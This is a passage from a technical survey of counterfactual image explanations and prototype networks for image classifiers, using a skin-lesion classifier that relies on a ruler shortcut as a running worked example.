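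Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, object that DVCE needs a robust classifier trained on very similar data, which a hospital may not have, and that this classifier influences the pictures. Their method, LDCE, takes a second signal from the diffusion model instead. It uses a diffusion model that can generate images from a class name or a text description, and runs it twice to predict the noise, once with the target class given and once without. The difference between the two predictions shows which changes would make the picture look more like that class, according to the diffusion model.

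LDCE divides the image into patches and measures the angle between this difference and the classifier's gradient in each patch. It sets the classifier's gradient to zero in patches where the angle is above a threshold, and the rest of the gradient steers the process. So the diffusion model can block a change that the classifier's gradient would make, but the direction of any remaining change comes from the classifier. This should remove adversarial noise, but it could also remove the ruler from the explanation if the diffusion model doesn't associate rulers with malignant lesions.

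LDCE works on an autoencoder's compressed latent vectors instead of on pixels, which makes it faster. Compression alone does not make the changes visible. When Farid and colleagues searched the autoencoder's latent space by gradient, without a diffusion model, they again got invisible changes.

### Restricting where the edit can go

DiME, DVCE and LDCE can alter the whole photograph, including parts that have nothing to do with the label. MaskDiME, which Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) present in *MaskDiME*, limits the edit to the places where the classifier's gradient is largest. At each step it calculates the gradient for the current clean estimate and marks the top 5% or 10% of positions, slightly widened. Call this mask $M$, with the value 1 at marked positions and 0 elsewhere. The next image is

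$$u_{t-1} = M \odot (\text{steered image}) + (1 - M)\odot (\text{original with noise added})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. At the last step the added noise is zero, so everything outside the mask is the original photograph. A second, smaller mask does the same for the clean estimate. The masks move as the picture changes, and the method needs no new training.

MaskDiME replaces DiME's repeated denoising with the one-step estimate, and Guo and colleagues report that it runs more than 30 times faster. With the estimate alone, the label changed in only 55.2% of cases in their test on smiles in CelebA. Making the steering eight times stronger raised this to 100% but left visible artefacts, most of which the masks removed.

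Because the mask comes from a saliency map, it can miss a feature that the classifier uses. If the ruler's effect has saturated, its gradient is near zero, so the mask leaves it out and the edit can't remove it. Recalculating the mask helps only if changes elsewhere make the ruler's gradient large again. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can also put the mask in the wrong place on ImageNet. They show that their edits agree better than earlier ones with a gradient-based saliency map of the same classifier, but this is weak evidence for the edits because gradients also determined where they could be made.

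### Going past the boundary

LeapFactual addresses a different fault. A search that stops as soon as the label changes may return an image that the classifier labels a 6 but hardly looks like one. Cao and colleagues also want a method that works when the classifier's gradient cannot be calculated.

LeapFactual uses flow matching, which trains a network to give a direction and speed at every point in a latent space. Following these directions and speeds from random noise leads to the latent vector of a realistic image. The network also receives a class label. During training, this is the classifier's predicted label, so the paths reflect how the classifier divides the images. To edit a photograph, LeapFactual follows the path backwards under the current label, which removes the class information, and then forwards under the target label, which adds that of the new class.

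Their toy example treats a position in latent space as a class centre plus the image's own style. In one dimension, suppose the malignant centre is 0.25, the benign centre is −0.25, and a photograph classed as malignant lies at 0.35. Going backwards subtracts the malignant centre, which leaves a style of 0.10. Going forwards as benign adds the benign centre, which gives −0.15. In practice the method takes many partial steps and checks the label after each, so it can stop at a blend of the two classes. If the user wants a more typical example of the target class, the method can go further forwards than it went backwards.

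On a set of handwritten digits, 98.7% of LeapFactual's images received the target label. A gradient search in the latent space reached 82.8%, and a generator trained with the classifier's output as its input reached 94.2%. LeapFactual also distorted most properties of the handwriting less.

Cao and colleagues then tested the effect of the extra steps. They trained a classifier on a fifth of a collection of galaxy photographs, and it reached 81.1% accuracy. Adding all its ordinary counterfactuals to the training data, labelled with the target class, lowered accuracy to 79.7%. Adding the images made with the extra steps instead raised it to 82.4%, so these images probably do look more like their new class. They are useful as training data, but they change more than is needed to alter the classifier's label. A doctor who wants to know what would have altered the label needs the image from the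 point where it changed.

### What the usual scores measure

Researchers compare these methods with four kinds of score:

| Property | Usual score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label change | Flip rate, the share of images that get another label | Whether anyone can see the change |
| Closeness | Pixel distance, or similarity according to a second network | Whether the changed part matters to the classifier |
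| Realism | FID, which compares the statistics of edited and real images | The quality of any single image |
| Sparsity | Number of labelled attributes that changed | Attributes that nobody labelled |

A high flip rate means little by itself, because an adversarial attack can achieve a perfect one. Leaving the flip rate out can also mislead, since Jeanneret and colleagues found that earlier studies had calculated their other scores only on successful edits. When they reran one of those studies' methods, DiVE, it changed the label in only 44.6% of its attempts on smiles, compared with 97.6% for DiME.

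Studies of faces often measure closeness with a face-recognition network, which checks that the portrait still shows the same person. Studies of other images compare latent vectors from a general-purpose network. Farid and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.83) between the similarity of these vectors and the flip rate across the methods they compared. A method can score well on closeness partly by failing to change anything.

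Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) runs generated and real images through a network and compares the averages and spread of the resulting vectors. A lower score is better. Vaeth and colleagues point out that FID describes a whole set of images, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether a particular image is realistic. They propose measuring how probable each image is under a generative model. Copying the original photograph also lowers FID. For smiles in CelebA, MaskDiME scores 0.71 and DiME 3.17, but MaskDiME copies most of each original. A corrected version of FID compares the edits with photographs that the method hasn't edited. It gives scores of 3.29 and 4.89, so much of MaskDiME's advantage disappears.

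The usual sparsity score for faces relies on a network that recognises labelled attributes such as makeup and earrings. Jeanneret and colleagues call this score misleading. In CelebA, smiling is correlated with high cheekbones. If a smile classifier has learned to use cheekbones, a good counterfactual should change them, but the score would penalise that change. They also say that the standard scores ignore whether a method can produce several different explanations.

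The scores can also disagree. Guo and colleagues collected these results for turning sorrels (reddish-brown horses) into zebras on ImageNet:

| Method | Flip rate | FID (low is good) | Similarity to the original (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0% | 222.9 | 0.19 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 33.1 | 0.62 |
| LDCE, with class names | 88.0% | 84.2 | 0.78 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 32.5 | 0.94 |

LDCE changes the label more often than DVCE but produces less realistic sets of images. MaskDiME has the best results in the table on all three scores, though RCSB, which is not in the table, had a much better FID of 8.0. Most of the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, so the conditions may have differed. Guo and colleagues also concede that there are no correct answers to compare counterfactuals with. A method could do well on every score in the table without showing what the classifier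 relies on.

### What "smallest" means in practice

All these methods aim for a small change, but none guarantees the smallest. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews why. Deciding whether a change of size $k$ or less can make a ReLU network assign an input the target label is NP-complete. A proposed change can be checked quickly, but a method that always answered the question quickly would also quickly solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found a fast solution. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

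Artelt and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even a change that is nearly the smallest can't be found efficiently if P ≠ NP. Let $n$ be the number of nodes in the network and $p(n)$ any polynomial, such as $n^2$. Then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the best one, even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The factor applies to the combined objective of Wachter and colleagues, which adds the error in the output to the size of the change, so it doesn't mean that edited images are typically that many times farther from the original than necessary.

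Their proofs are for inputs that are either on or off. An engineer would face such a problem if she divided the lesion photograph into 30 regions and let the search keep each one or replace it with skin, which gives about a billion versions. Artelt and colleagues say the question is largely open for pixels that vary continuously. The results also concern the hardest networks, and finding a counterfactual for the lesion classifier may be much easier. Artelt and colleagues recommend looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one.

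In practice, a "minimal" change is the smallest one that a particular search found, and it depends on the distance measure, the generator, the starting noise and the stopping rule. DiME, for example, tries up to three weights and stops at the first that changes the label, but a weight between those it tried might have changed the label with a smaller edit.

An engineer can check whether every change in an edit is necessary by undoing the changes one at a time. In the lesion example, the border contributed 1.2 and the ruler 1.0 to the lead of 1.5. Suppose a method returns a picture with a smooth border, no ruler and slightly paler skin, which lowers the lead by another 0.1. The lead is now −0.8 and the label is benign. Restoring the skin tone raises the lead to −0.7 and the label stays benign, so that change was unnecessary. Restoring the ruler as well raises the lead to 0.3 and changes the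 label to malignant, so removing the ruler was necessary given the smooth border.

A different edit might have changed the label without removing the ruler. If the search had smoothed the border and lightened the lesion enough to take off another 0.4, the malignant lead would have been −0.1. The doctor would then have seen a picture labeled benign with the ruler untouched, even though the ruler had added 1.0 to the lead. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

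## Does a counterfactual image show the classifier's reasons or the generator's?

A counterfactual image shows at least that the classifier labels the edited picture differently from the original photograph. But the two usually differ in several ways, and a generator helped to choose those differences. Kelly and colleagues object that this uses one black-box model to explain another. An edit might reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about how images look, or a quirk of the search, and the picture doesn't show which. The same problem arose with the zebra that a generator drew for a stripe classifier.

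### One picture, three classifiers

Suppose the lesion classifier depends only on the ruler. Let $r$ be how clearly a ruler shows and $b$ how ragged the border is, both from 0 to 1, and let the lead of malignant over benign be $s = 4r - 2$. The photograph has $r = b = 1$, so the lead is 2. The generator has learned from the clinic's photographs that rulers and ragged borders occur together, and one number $u$ in its latent space controls both, with $r = u$ and $b = u$. A search for a benign version follows the slope

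$$\frac{ds}{du} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial r}\frac{dr}{du} + \frac{\partial s}{\partial b}\frac{db}{du} = 4\times 1 + 0\times 1 = 4$$

The slope comes entirely from the ruler, but lowering $u$ also smooths the border. At $u = 0.4$ the lead is −0.4, so the label is benign, and the image has a faint ruler and a much smoother border. A dermatologist will probably attribute the benign label to the border, because that is where she would look.

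Two other classifiers would produce exactly the same picture. One depends only on the border, with a lead of $4b - 2$, and one depends on both, with a lead of $2r + 2b - 2$. With this generator all three leads equal $4u - 2$. Only separate edits tell the classifiers apart:

| Classifier depends on | Original lead | Both changed to 0.4 | Border alone | Ruler alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ruler | 2 | −0.4 | 2 | −0.4 |
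| the border | 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| both equally | 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Real generators have many latent numbers, so the coupling would usually be looser than this. Diffusion models can produce it differently, when the classifier's gradient fades the ruler and later denoising steps redraw the surroundings to match a photograph without one.

Some researchers see the coupling as a merit. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, trained a network to shift faces along one attribute at a time in a GAN's latent space. Other attributes changed too, which they take as a sign that the method samples from a more realistic distribution. They have a point, because the clinic's staff place a ruler beside lesions that worry them. If this lesion had had a smooth border, the photograph would probably have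 had no ruler, so an edit that changes both represents that situation fairly. But the doctor asked how the classifier responds to its input, and answering that requires changing the border alone.

The coupling also distorts scores calculated from such edits. Alipour and colleagues define the necessity of an attribute as

$$\mathrm{NEC} = P(\hat y_{A \leftarrow \hat a} \mid a, y)$$

An attribute's necessity score is the probability that an image with attribute value $a$ and the positive label $y$ would get the other label, $\hat y$, if the attribute had the value $\hat a$ instead. Suppose that smoothing the border also removes the ruler in 60 of 100 photographs that the ruler classifier labels malignant. The border then gets a necessity score of 0.6, although the correct score is 0.

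The generator does not have to learn from the same images as the classifier. Using different images can introduce correlations that were absent from the classifier's training data, but an engineer could also use them to separate correlated features. If she trains the generator on photographs from a clinic that places rulers regardless of how a lesion looks, those photographs would not teach it to change the ruler and the lesion together.

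Some methods use a third network as a helper, such as DVCE's robust classifier. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) object that observers may mistake the helper's contribution for the knowledge of the classifier under study. They add that the picture comes mainly from the helper when the two networks' gradients differ greatly. DVCE's cone limits the helper's share of each step, but the studied classifier's share tends to look like noise, so the visible changes may well come from the helper.

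### Building the edit from the classifier's own evidence

Kelly and colleagues try to avoid the problem by doing without a generator. They start with images that the classifier labels as diseased. For each one, their tool ReX finds in advance a set of pixels that is sufficient for the label, or a complete set, which also changes the label when masked. To explain why another image got the label healthy, the method goes through these steps:

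1. Find the diseased-labelled image closest to it, by the straight-line distance between their pixel values.
2. List the distinct pixel values inside that image's explanation.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy-labelled image, at the position of the explanation in the other image or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier. Repeat with larger steps until the label changes or the image is too far from the original.
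5. If that fails, try a larger rectangle.

An optional last step smooths the rectangle's outline. The method involves no randomness, and an engineer can trace every change to pixel values in a known image.

The researchers tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that existing classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. They compared it with GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. An edit $x'$ of an image $x$ counted as a success only if the label changed and the distance $d(x, x')$ was below a threshold $t$. They measured distance with several metrics, including LPIPS, which compares the images' representations inside a trained network, and SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

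The version that used complete sets succeeded on 85% of the brain scans at thresholds of 0.25 for LPIPS and 0.2 for SSIM, and on 67% of the skin images at thresholds of 0.48 and 0.21. It did better than the other methods at thresholds this strict. At looser thresholds on the skin images, the GAN, the diffusion model and simply pasting in the other image's complete set all did better than it, though pasting sometimes replaced the entire lesion.

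The loosest threshold was the 99th percentile of the distances between different images in the dataset. Kelly and colleagues measured the distance between each original brain scan and the GAN's edited version directly in pixel values, and none of these distances fell below the threshold. Each edited scan was therefore farther from its original than almost any two scans in the dataset were from each other.

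Kelly and colleagues also measured the distances between different patients' images before and after editing. Their own method roughly preserved these distances, but the GAN's outputs were much closer to each other than the originals had been. They conclude that the GAN had learned a shortcut of its own, turning every image into much the same picture. The diffusion model's outputs also tended to be closer together than the originals for the skin images, but further apart for the brain scans. They note that shortcuts in the classifier may have contributed, but reliance on a ruler wouldn't by itself make the outputs so similar, because adding the same ruler to every photograph would leave the patients' skin as different as before.

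### The closest edit may not be the most faithful

The comparison shows that the generators changed much more than necessary. It doesn't show that the smaller edits reveal what the classifier relies on, because an adversarial example would score nearly perfectly on the same test. Kelly and colleagues accept that a small change with no medical meaning may alter the label, and they say exposing such changes is the method's purpose. An engineer looking for weaknesses can use that information, but a doctor learns little from it about why an ordinary photograph got its label.

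Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) refuse to report closeness in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They say it "rewards the wrong thing", since an edit that spreads many small changes over an image scores well even though the user learns nothing from it. This criticism applies more to the score than to Kelly and colleagues' edits, which stay within one patch and use pixel values from a real image.

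But the method transfers only the values, not their arrangement. Suppose the explanation for the nearest malignant-labelled photograph is a ruler. The list then contains the white of the ruler and the black of its tick marks, so within the rectangle lighter skin moves towards white and darker skin towards black. The result is a high-contrast patch of the patient's own skin with no ruler in it. If this changes the label, the doctor still cannot tell that rulers are the reason.

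The method also makes assumptions, such as the choice of reference images, the distance measure and the value that ReX uses to mask pixels, but these are easier to inspect than a GAN's weights. Kelly and colleagues kept LPIPS out of the search because it would have added another black box. They acknowledge that a reference set with little variety limits the edits the method can find. They ran both generative methods with default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

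### Restricting the region

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* keeps the generator but limits which parts of the image it can change. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) begin with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had edited until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another bird. The method had changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. They argue that such scattered edits invite confirmation bias, because a viewer who expects the head to matter sees that it has changed and stops looking.

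Their remedy is to choose a region $R$ in advance and draw the edited image from

$$p\big(x \mid \text{the label of } x \text{ is } y',\; (1-R)\odot x = (1-R)\odot x^*\big)$$

Here $x^*$ is the original photograph, $y'$ is the target label, and $R$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, where nothing changes. The region can come from a saliency map, a program that outlines a named object, or the user's own brush strokes. For the jay, an edit confined to the head and another confined to the body each changed the label.

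This would help with the ruler classifier. If the engineer allows changes only to the lesion's border, smoothing it leaves the lead at 2, but if she allows changes only to the ruler, fading it changes the label to benign. The generator's tendency to change both together no longer matters, because it can't change the other feature.

However, editing a region can change the label even if the region's original content hardly mattered. Sobieski and colleagues also tried randomly assigned regions that covered 10–20% of an image and often missed the most influential pixels. The label still changed in 87.6% of cases for zebras and sorrels, 96.6% for cheetahs and cougars, and 96.9% for two breeds of cat. They present this as evidence of versatility, but it also means that a successful edit doesn't show why the classifier chose the original label. A generator could turn a benign label into a malignant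 one by drawing a ruler on an empty corner of skin, and that wouldn't make the empty skin a reason for the benign label. To test whether the original content mattered, the engineer has to replace it with something neutral, without steering the replacement towards the other label.

Several properties can also change together inside one region. The region constraint doesn't separate the colour of the bird's feathers from their texture, for example. Sobieski and colleagues note that their explanations miss changes in how objects interact. They add that the classifier's reasoning remains difficult to verify without a known correct answer, even when a picture seems intuitive.

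Luu and colleagues take their region from a heatmap of the original label, so their method shares the weakness of MaskDiME's masks.

### Does a second classifier's agreement help?

Bender and colleagues give three conditions for an edited image $\tilde x$ of a photograph $x$ to be faithful to a classifier:

- The edited image is realistic.
- Realistic images very close to it also get the new label.
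- The change points in the direction $w$ to which the classifier's decision responds most strongly near $x$, so that $|\cos(x - \tilde x, w)| \approx 1$.

The third condition would catch the generator in the ruler example. With the ruler as the first coordinate and the border as the second, the classifier responds in the direction $w = (1, 0)$, and the edit changed both features by 0.6. The cosine is

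$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.71$$

An edit to the ruler alone would score 1. But nobody can check this directly in a real photograph, because the space of realistic images is unknown and high-dimensional.

As their main substitute, Bender and colleagues therefore train a second classifier, the surrogate, to copy the first one's outputs, starting from different initial weights. They then calculate the share of label changes that the surrogate reproduces. An edit that exploits a quirk of the first classifier's weights should fail on the surrogate, so the check helps identify ordinary adversarial noise. On a classifier of blond hair in celebrity portraits, the surrogate reproduced only 19.9% of the label changes caused by DiME's edits.

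Bender and colleagues concede that a pattern able to fool every classifier trained on the same data would still pass the check. Such a pattern could also do well on their other measures, which use additional networks. The check doesn't detect coupled features either. If a surrogate also depends on the ruler, it will change its label when the ruler fades, whatever happens to the border.

The check could do even worse in the ruler example, rejecting the correct explanation and accepting a misleading one. Suppose rulers and ragged borders always occur together in the surrogate's training images. The surrogate can then match the ruler classifier perfectly on those images by depending only on the border. Removing only the ruler gives the correct explanation, but changes only the original classifier's label, so the check rejects that edit as adversarial. An edit that changes both features changes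 both labels and passes, although it wrongly suggests that the border matters to the original classifier.

Perfect coincidence is an extreme case, but accurate classifiers do differ in this way. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that two networks with strong accuracy on a task involving eyeglasses relied on different features, including quite distinct spurious ones. A surrogate trained to copy the original's outputs should resemble it more than two independently trained networks resemble each other, but the copying constrains the surrogate only on the kinds of image it was trained on. Agreement between surrogate and original shows only whether they share an effect, so it cannot identify a fault peculiar to the hospital's own classifier, which is the kind the hospital most needs to know about.

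Bender and colleagues put more weight on whether the edits help to repair the classifier. A teacher, which can be a person or a classifier without the shortcut, examines each edit that changed the label. If only a shortcut changed, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. After retraining, they measure accuracy on real images, averaged over the combinations of class and shortcut. The resulting score, Gain, is roughly the percentage of the remaining error that the repair removed. For the blond-hair classifier, they report:

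| Method | Label changes that the surrogate reproduces | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 19.9% | 16.0 |
| DAE | 95.4% | 5.0 |
| SCE | 96.5% | 23.4 |
| DiDAE (their method) | 82.7% | 35.5 |

High agreement can mean little. The surrogate confirmed almost all the label changes made by DAE, which edits images with a diffusion autoencoder, but a single edit altered hair colour, makeup and apparent gender together. SCE, a slower gradient-based method, had the highest agreement in the table, yet it often produced masks and textures that no longer looked like faces. The Gain figures are also uncertain, because DAE's varied widely between repeated runs and those for DiME and SCE come from one run each. Bender and colleagues also call Gain coarse and dependent on the teacher. It measures whether a set of edits was useful for retraining, and a set can be useful even if some of its images are misleading.

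### Changing one attribute at a time

The table of three classifiers suggests a more direct test, which is to change each attribute separately and run the original classifier on the result. DiDAE automates this. A frozen network turns the photograph into a vector, and a dictionary supplies directions for moving it, ideally one per concept. The method moves the vector along a single direction, to the limit of the range found in real images. A diffusion model then turns the new vector into a picture.

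The last stage checks the picture. DiDAE first uses a simple approximation of the classifier to predict which moves will change the label, then runs the real classifier on the picture. It counts a change as verified only if the real classifier's label changed and re-encoding the picture shows that the intended component moved in the intended direction.

Verifying label changes on decoded pictures can rule out most of them. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on data in which they had made a jet of water a shortcut. In the approximation, the water-jet direction changed 444 labels, and a direction that a program had named "hertfordshire" came second with 309. On the decoded pictures, 92 of the water-jet changes survived the checks, but only 4 of the "hertfordshire" changes did.

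The same procedure suggested that a classifier of freight and passenger cars used railway tracks as a shortcut that Bender and colleagues say nobody had reported before. The classifier's label changed in 40 verified cases, and it labelled some empty tracks as freight cars. Retraining on the edits raised the average accuracy slightly, from 96.4% to 97.2%.

Even so, the verification confirms only that the intended component changed, not that everything else stayed the same. Bender and colleagues admit that the track edits often rearranged the whole scene, so an engineer would still want to erase the tracks from some ordinary photographs by hand. DiDAE also won't suggest a feature if the dictionary has no direction for it.

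A generator can also change the classifier's output before it makes any intended edit. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *GRAIL* with recordings such as heartbeats. Their method regenerates part of a signal to see how much that part contributed, and they write that the choice of replacement "is the explanation". They always report a residual, the classifier's output for the original minus its output for the generator's reconstruction with every feature kept.

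The same subtraction works for photographs. If the lesion photograph has a lead of 1.5 and its unedited reconstruction has a lead of 0.9, the generator accounts for 0.6 of any later drop. A small difference means that reconstruction barely changed the lead, but it doesn't rule out coupled features, which appear only when the generator edits the image.

### Classifiers that need no second model

The two-model objection doesn't apply if the same network both classifies the image and produces the edit. An exactly invertible classifier can do this, as in the earlier worked example. The border and the ruler can still be coupled, since the shortest edit in that example moved both. But the engineer can move either coordinate alone and know that the image reflects the classifier's own representation, provided that the coordinates correspond to features she can recognise. The image may look unnatural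 if no photograph has a similar vector.

The other option is a generative classifier, which applies Bayes' rule to $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of photograph $x$ under class $y$. Suppose that $\log p(x \mid y)$ is −1002 for malignant and −1004 for benign. The photograph is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable under malignant as under benign. If one lesion in ten is malignant, the odds before seeing the photograph are 9 to 1 for benign. The probability that the lesion is malignant is therefore $7.4/(7.4 + 9)$, or 45%, so the classifier labels it benign.

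A diffusion model can't calculate $p(x \mid y)$ in one pass, so the diffusion classifiers that Li and colleagues used estimate it from how well the model removes noise:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2\big]$$

The classifier adds known noise $\epsilon$ to the photograph to get $x_t$, then runs the diffusion model once for each class $y$ to predict that noise. If the noise at one pixel is 0.30 and the model predicts 0.28 for malignant and 0.24 for benign, the squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.0036. The classifier sums the errors over all pixels, averages over many samples of noise, and, if the classes are equally common, chooses the class with the lowest error. Because each pixel contributes its own error, an engineer can also see where in the photograph the errors differ between classes.

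Li and colleagues' other image tests favoured generative classifiers more clearly than the blond-hair test described earlier:

| Test | Standard classifier | Best other discriminative method | Generative classifier | Generative classifier on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 96.8% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
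| Later satellite images, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 62.8% |

The gaps between the last two columns suggest that the generative classifiers still relied partly on shortcuts, although images from a new hospital or a later year can be harder for other reasons. The advantage of generative classifiers also depends on the data. In simulated data, Li and colleagues combined a real feature with a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the real feature varied little within each class, a simple generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut. When the real feature was four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary discriminative one, both on familiar data and on examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. They conclude that generative classifiers rely more on whichever features predict the label most consistently. A lesion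 clinic could therefore be an unfavourable case, because ragged borders vary a lot and rulers look much alike.

A diffusion classifier has to run a large network many times for each class, and Li and colleagues say this currently takes an impractical amount of computation. A hospital with the computing power to run one would get pictures and labels from a single model, but the pictures would explain the new model's decisions. To find out whether a ruler had influenced last year's diagnoses, the hospital would still have to test the old classifier that made them.

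## How do prototype networks decide, and why are they said to explain themselves?

A hospital ready to replace its classifier could also choose a prototype network, which stores a set of latent vectors and calculates class scores from how close the input is to each one. Pictures of these vectors serve as the explanation, so the hospital doesn't need a separate method to work out afterwards what the network did.

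### Prototypes that a decoder draws

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built an early network of this type around an autoencoder. For handwritten digits, the encoder compresses 784 pixel values into a latent vector $z$ of 40 numbers. The network also holds 15 prototypes $p_j$, which are vectors of the same length. The logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum of squared distances:

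$$s_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\,\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

A prototype's weight for its own class is usually strongly negative, because a large distance from the prototype should count against the class. For the prototype that looks like a 0, this weight is −25.66, so an image far from that prototype gets a very low score for 0. The network therefore decides largely by ruling out classes whose prototypes are far from the image.

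The decoder turns each prototype into a picture. Training minimises the sum $E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$, where $E$ is the cross-entropy loss and $R$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. $R_1$ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, and $R_2$ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype. In a test on computer-drawn cars, where the label was one of 11 viewing angles, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars without $R_1$, and some of them looked alike without $R_2$.

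With both terms included, all 11 car prototypes had the same average colour. Li, Liu and colleagues infer that the network had learned that colour was unimportant for determining a car's angle. That is plausible, but $R_2$ would pull a prototype towards the middle of the cars around it anyway, where their colours average out.

The pictures can also mislead a user who doesn't see the weights. One digit prototype looks like a 2, but its weight is −4.82 for 7, −4.14 for 8 and only −2.69 for 2, so it affects the score for 2 less than the scores for 7 and 8.

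The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. On the cars, the figures were 93.5% and 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154. But these datasets are easy, and *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder does not produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs.

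### From photograph to label in ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the decoder. In their network, ProtoPNet, each prototype is the latent vector of one patch of a training photograph, so the patch itself can serve as the picture. They tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species, with 10 prototypes per species. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph, 224 pixels on each side, into a 7-by-7 grid with a latent vector at every position.
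2. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance $d$ to the vector at each of the 49 positions.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite when $d$ is 0.
4. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype.
5. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get the logit for each class.

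Suppose a ProtoPNet for skin lesions has two prototypes per class and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. Its closest matches in one photograph are:

| Prototype | Class | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of ruler | malignant | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Piece of ragged border | malignant | 1 | 0.69 |
| Piece of smooth border | benign | 4 | 0.22 |
| Evenly coloured skin | benign | 4 | 0.22 |

At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The logits are then

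$$s_{\text{malignant}} = 2.40 + 0.69 - 0.5\,(0.22 + 0.22) \approx 2.87$$

$$s_{\text{benign}} = 0.22 + 0.22 - 0.5\,(2.40 + 0.69) \approx -1.10$$

and the softmax gives malignant a probability of 98%. A doctor can see from the table that the ruler contributed far more than the border. An engineer can also calculate what a weaker match would have done. If the closest match to the ruler prototype were at a squared distance of 4 and nothing else changed, the probability would fall to 67%. She can't be sure that erasing the ruler from the photograph would have exactly this effect, because it might change the other distances too.

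To display a match, ProtoPNet stretches the 7-by-7 grid of similarities over the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. It displays the prototype in the same way, as a rectangle cut from the training photograph.

### How training places the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues hold the weights at 1 and −0.5 and adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. They minimise the cross-entropy loss plus weighted amounts of two further terms:

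$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p_j \text{ of class } y_i}\ \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2$$

$$\mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p_j \text{ of other classes}}\ \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2$$

The clustering term, Clst, is low when every training photograph contains a patch close to some prototype of its own class. The separation term, Sep, is low when every patch in every training photograph is far from the prototypes of other classes. If the lesion in the example is malignant, its photograph adds 0.1 to the sum in Clst and −4 to the sum in Sep.

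Chen and colleagues expect the separation term to favour prototypes that are characteristic of one class and absent from the rest. A ruler in the skin clinic's photographs fits that description well. Rulers look alike and seldom appear beside benign lesions, so a ruler prototype would do well on both terms. Neither term therefore protects the network against this shortcut. The separation term would discourage a ruler prototype only if the classes were, say, two cancers that the staff measure equally often.

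The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of its class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains all the latent patches of that class. After projection, the vector used in the calculation is exactly that of a known patch. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that without projection or a similar constraint, even the closest training patch can be arbitrarily far from the prototype, in which case a picture of that patch would not explain the calculation.

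Moving the prototypes could change some labels. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for photographs that the network classified correctly before the move. If each prototype moves only a short way and has a weight of 0 for other classes, the correct logit falls by at most

$$\Delta = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and no other logit rises by more than $\Delta$. Here $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. The label is therefore safe if the correct class leads by at least $2\Delta$. But the logarithm is always more than 0.69, so with 10 prototypes per class the theorem only covers photographs with a lead of about 14 or more.

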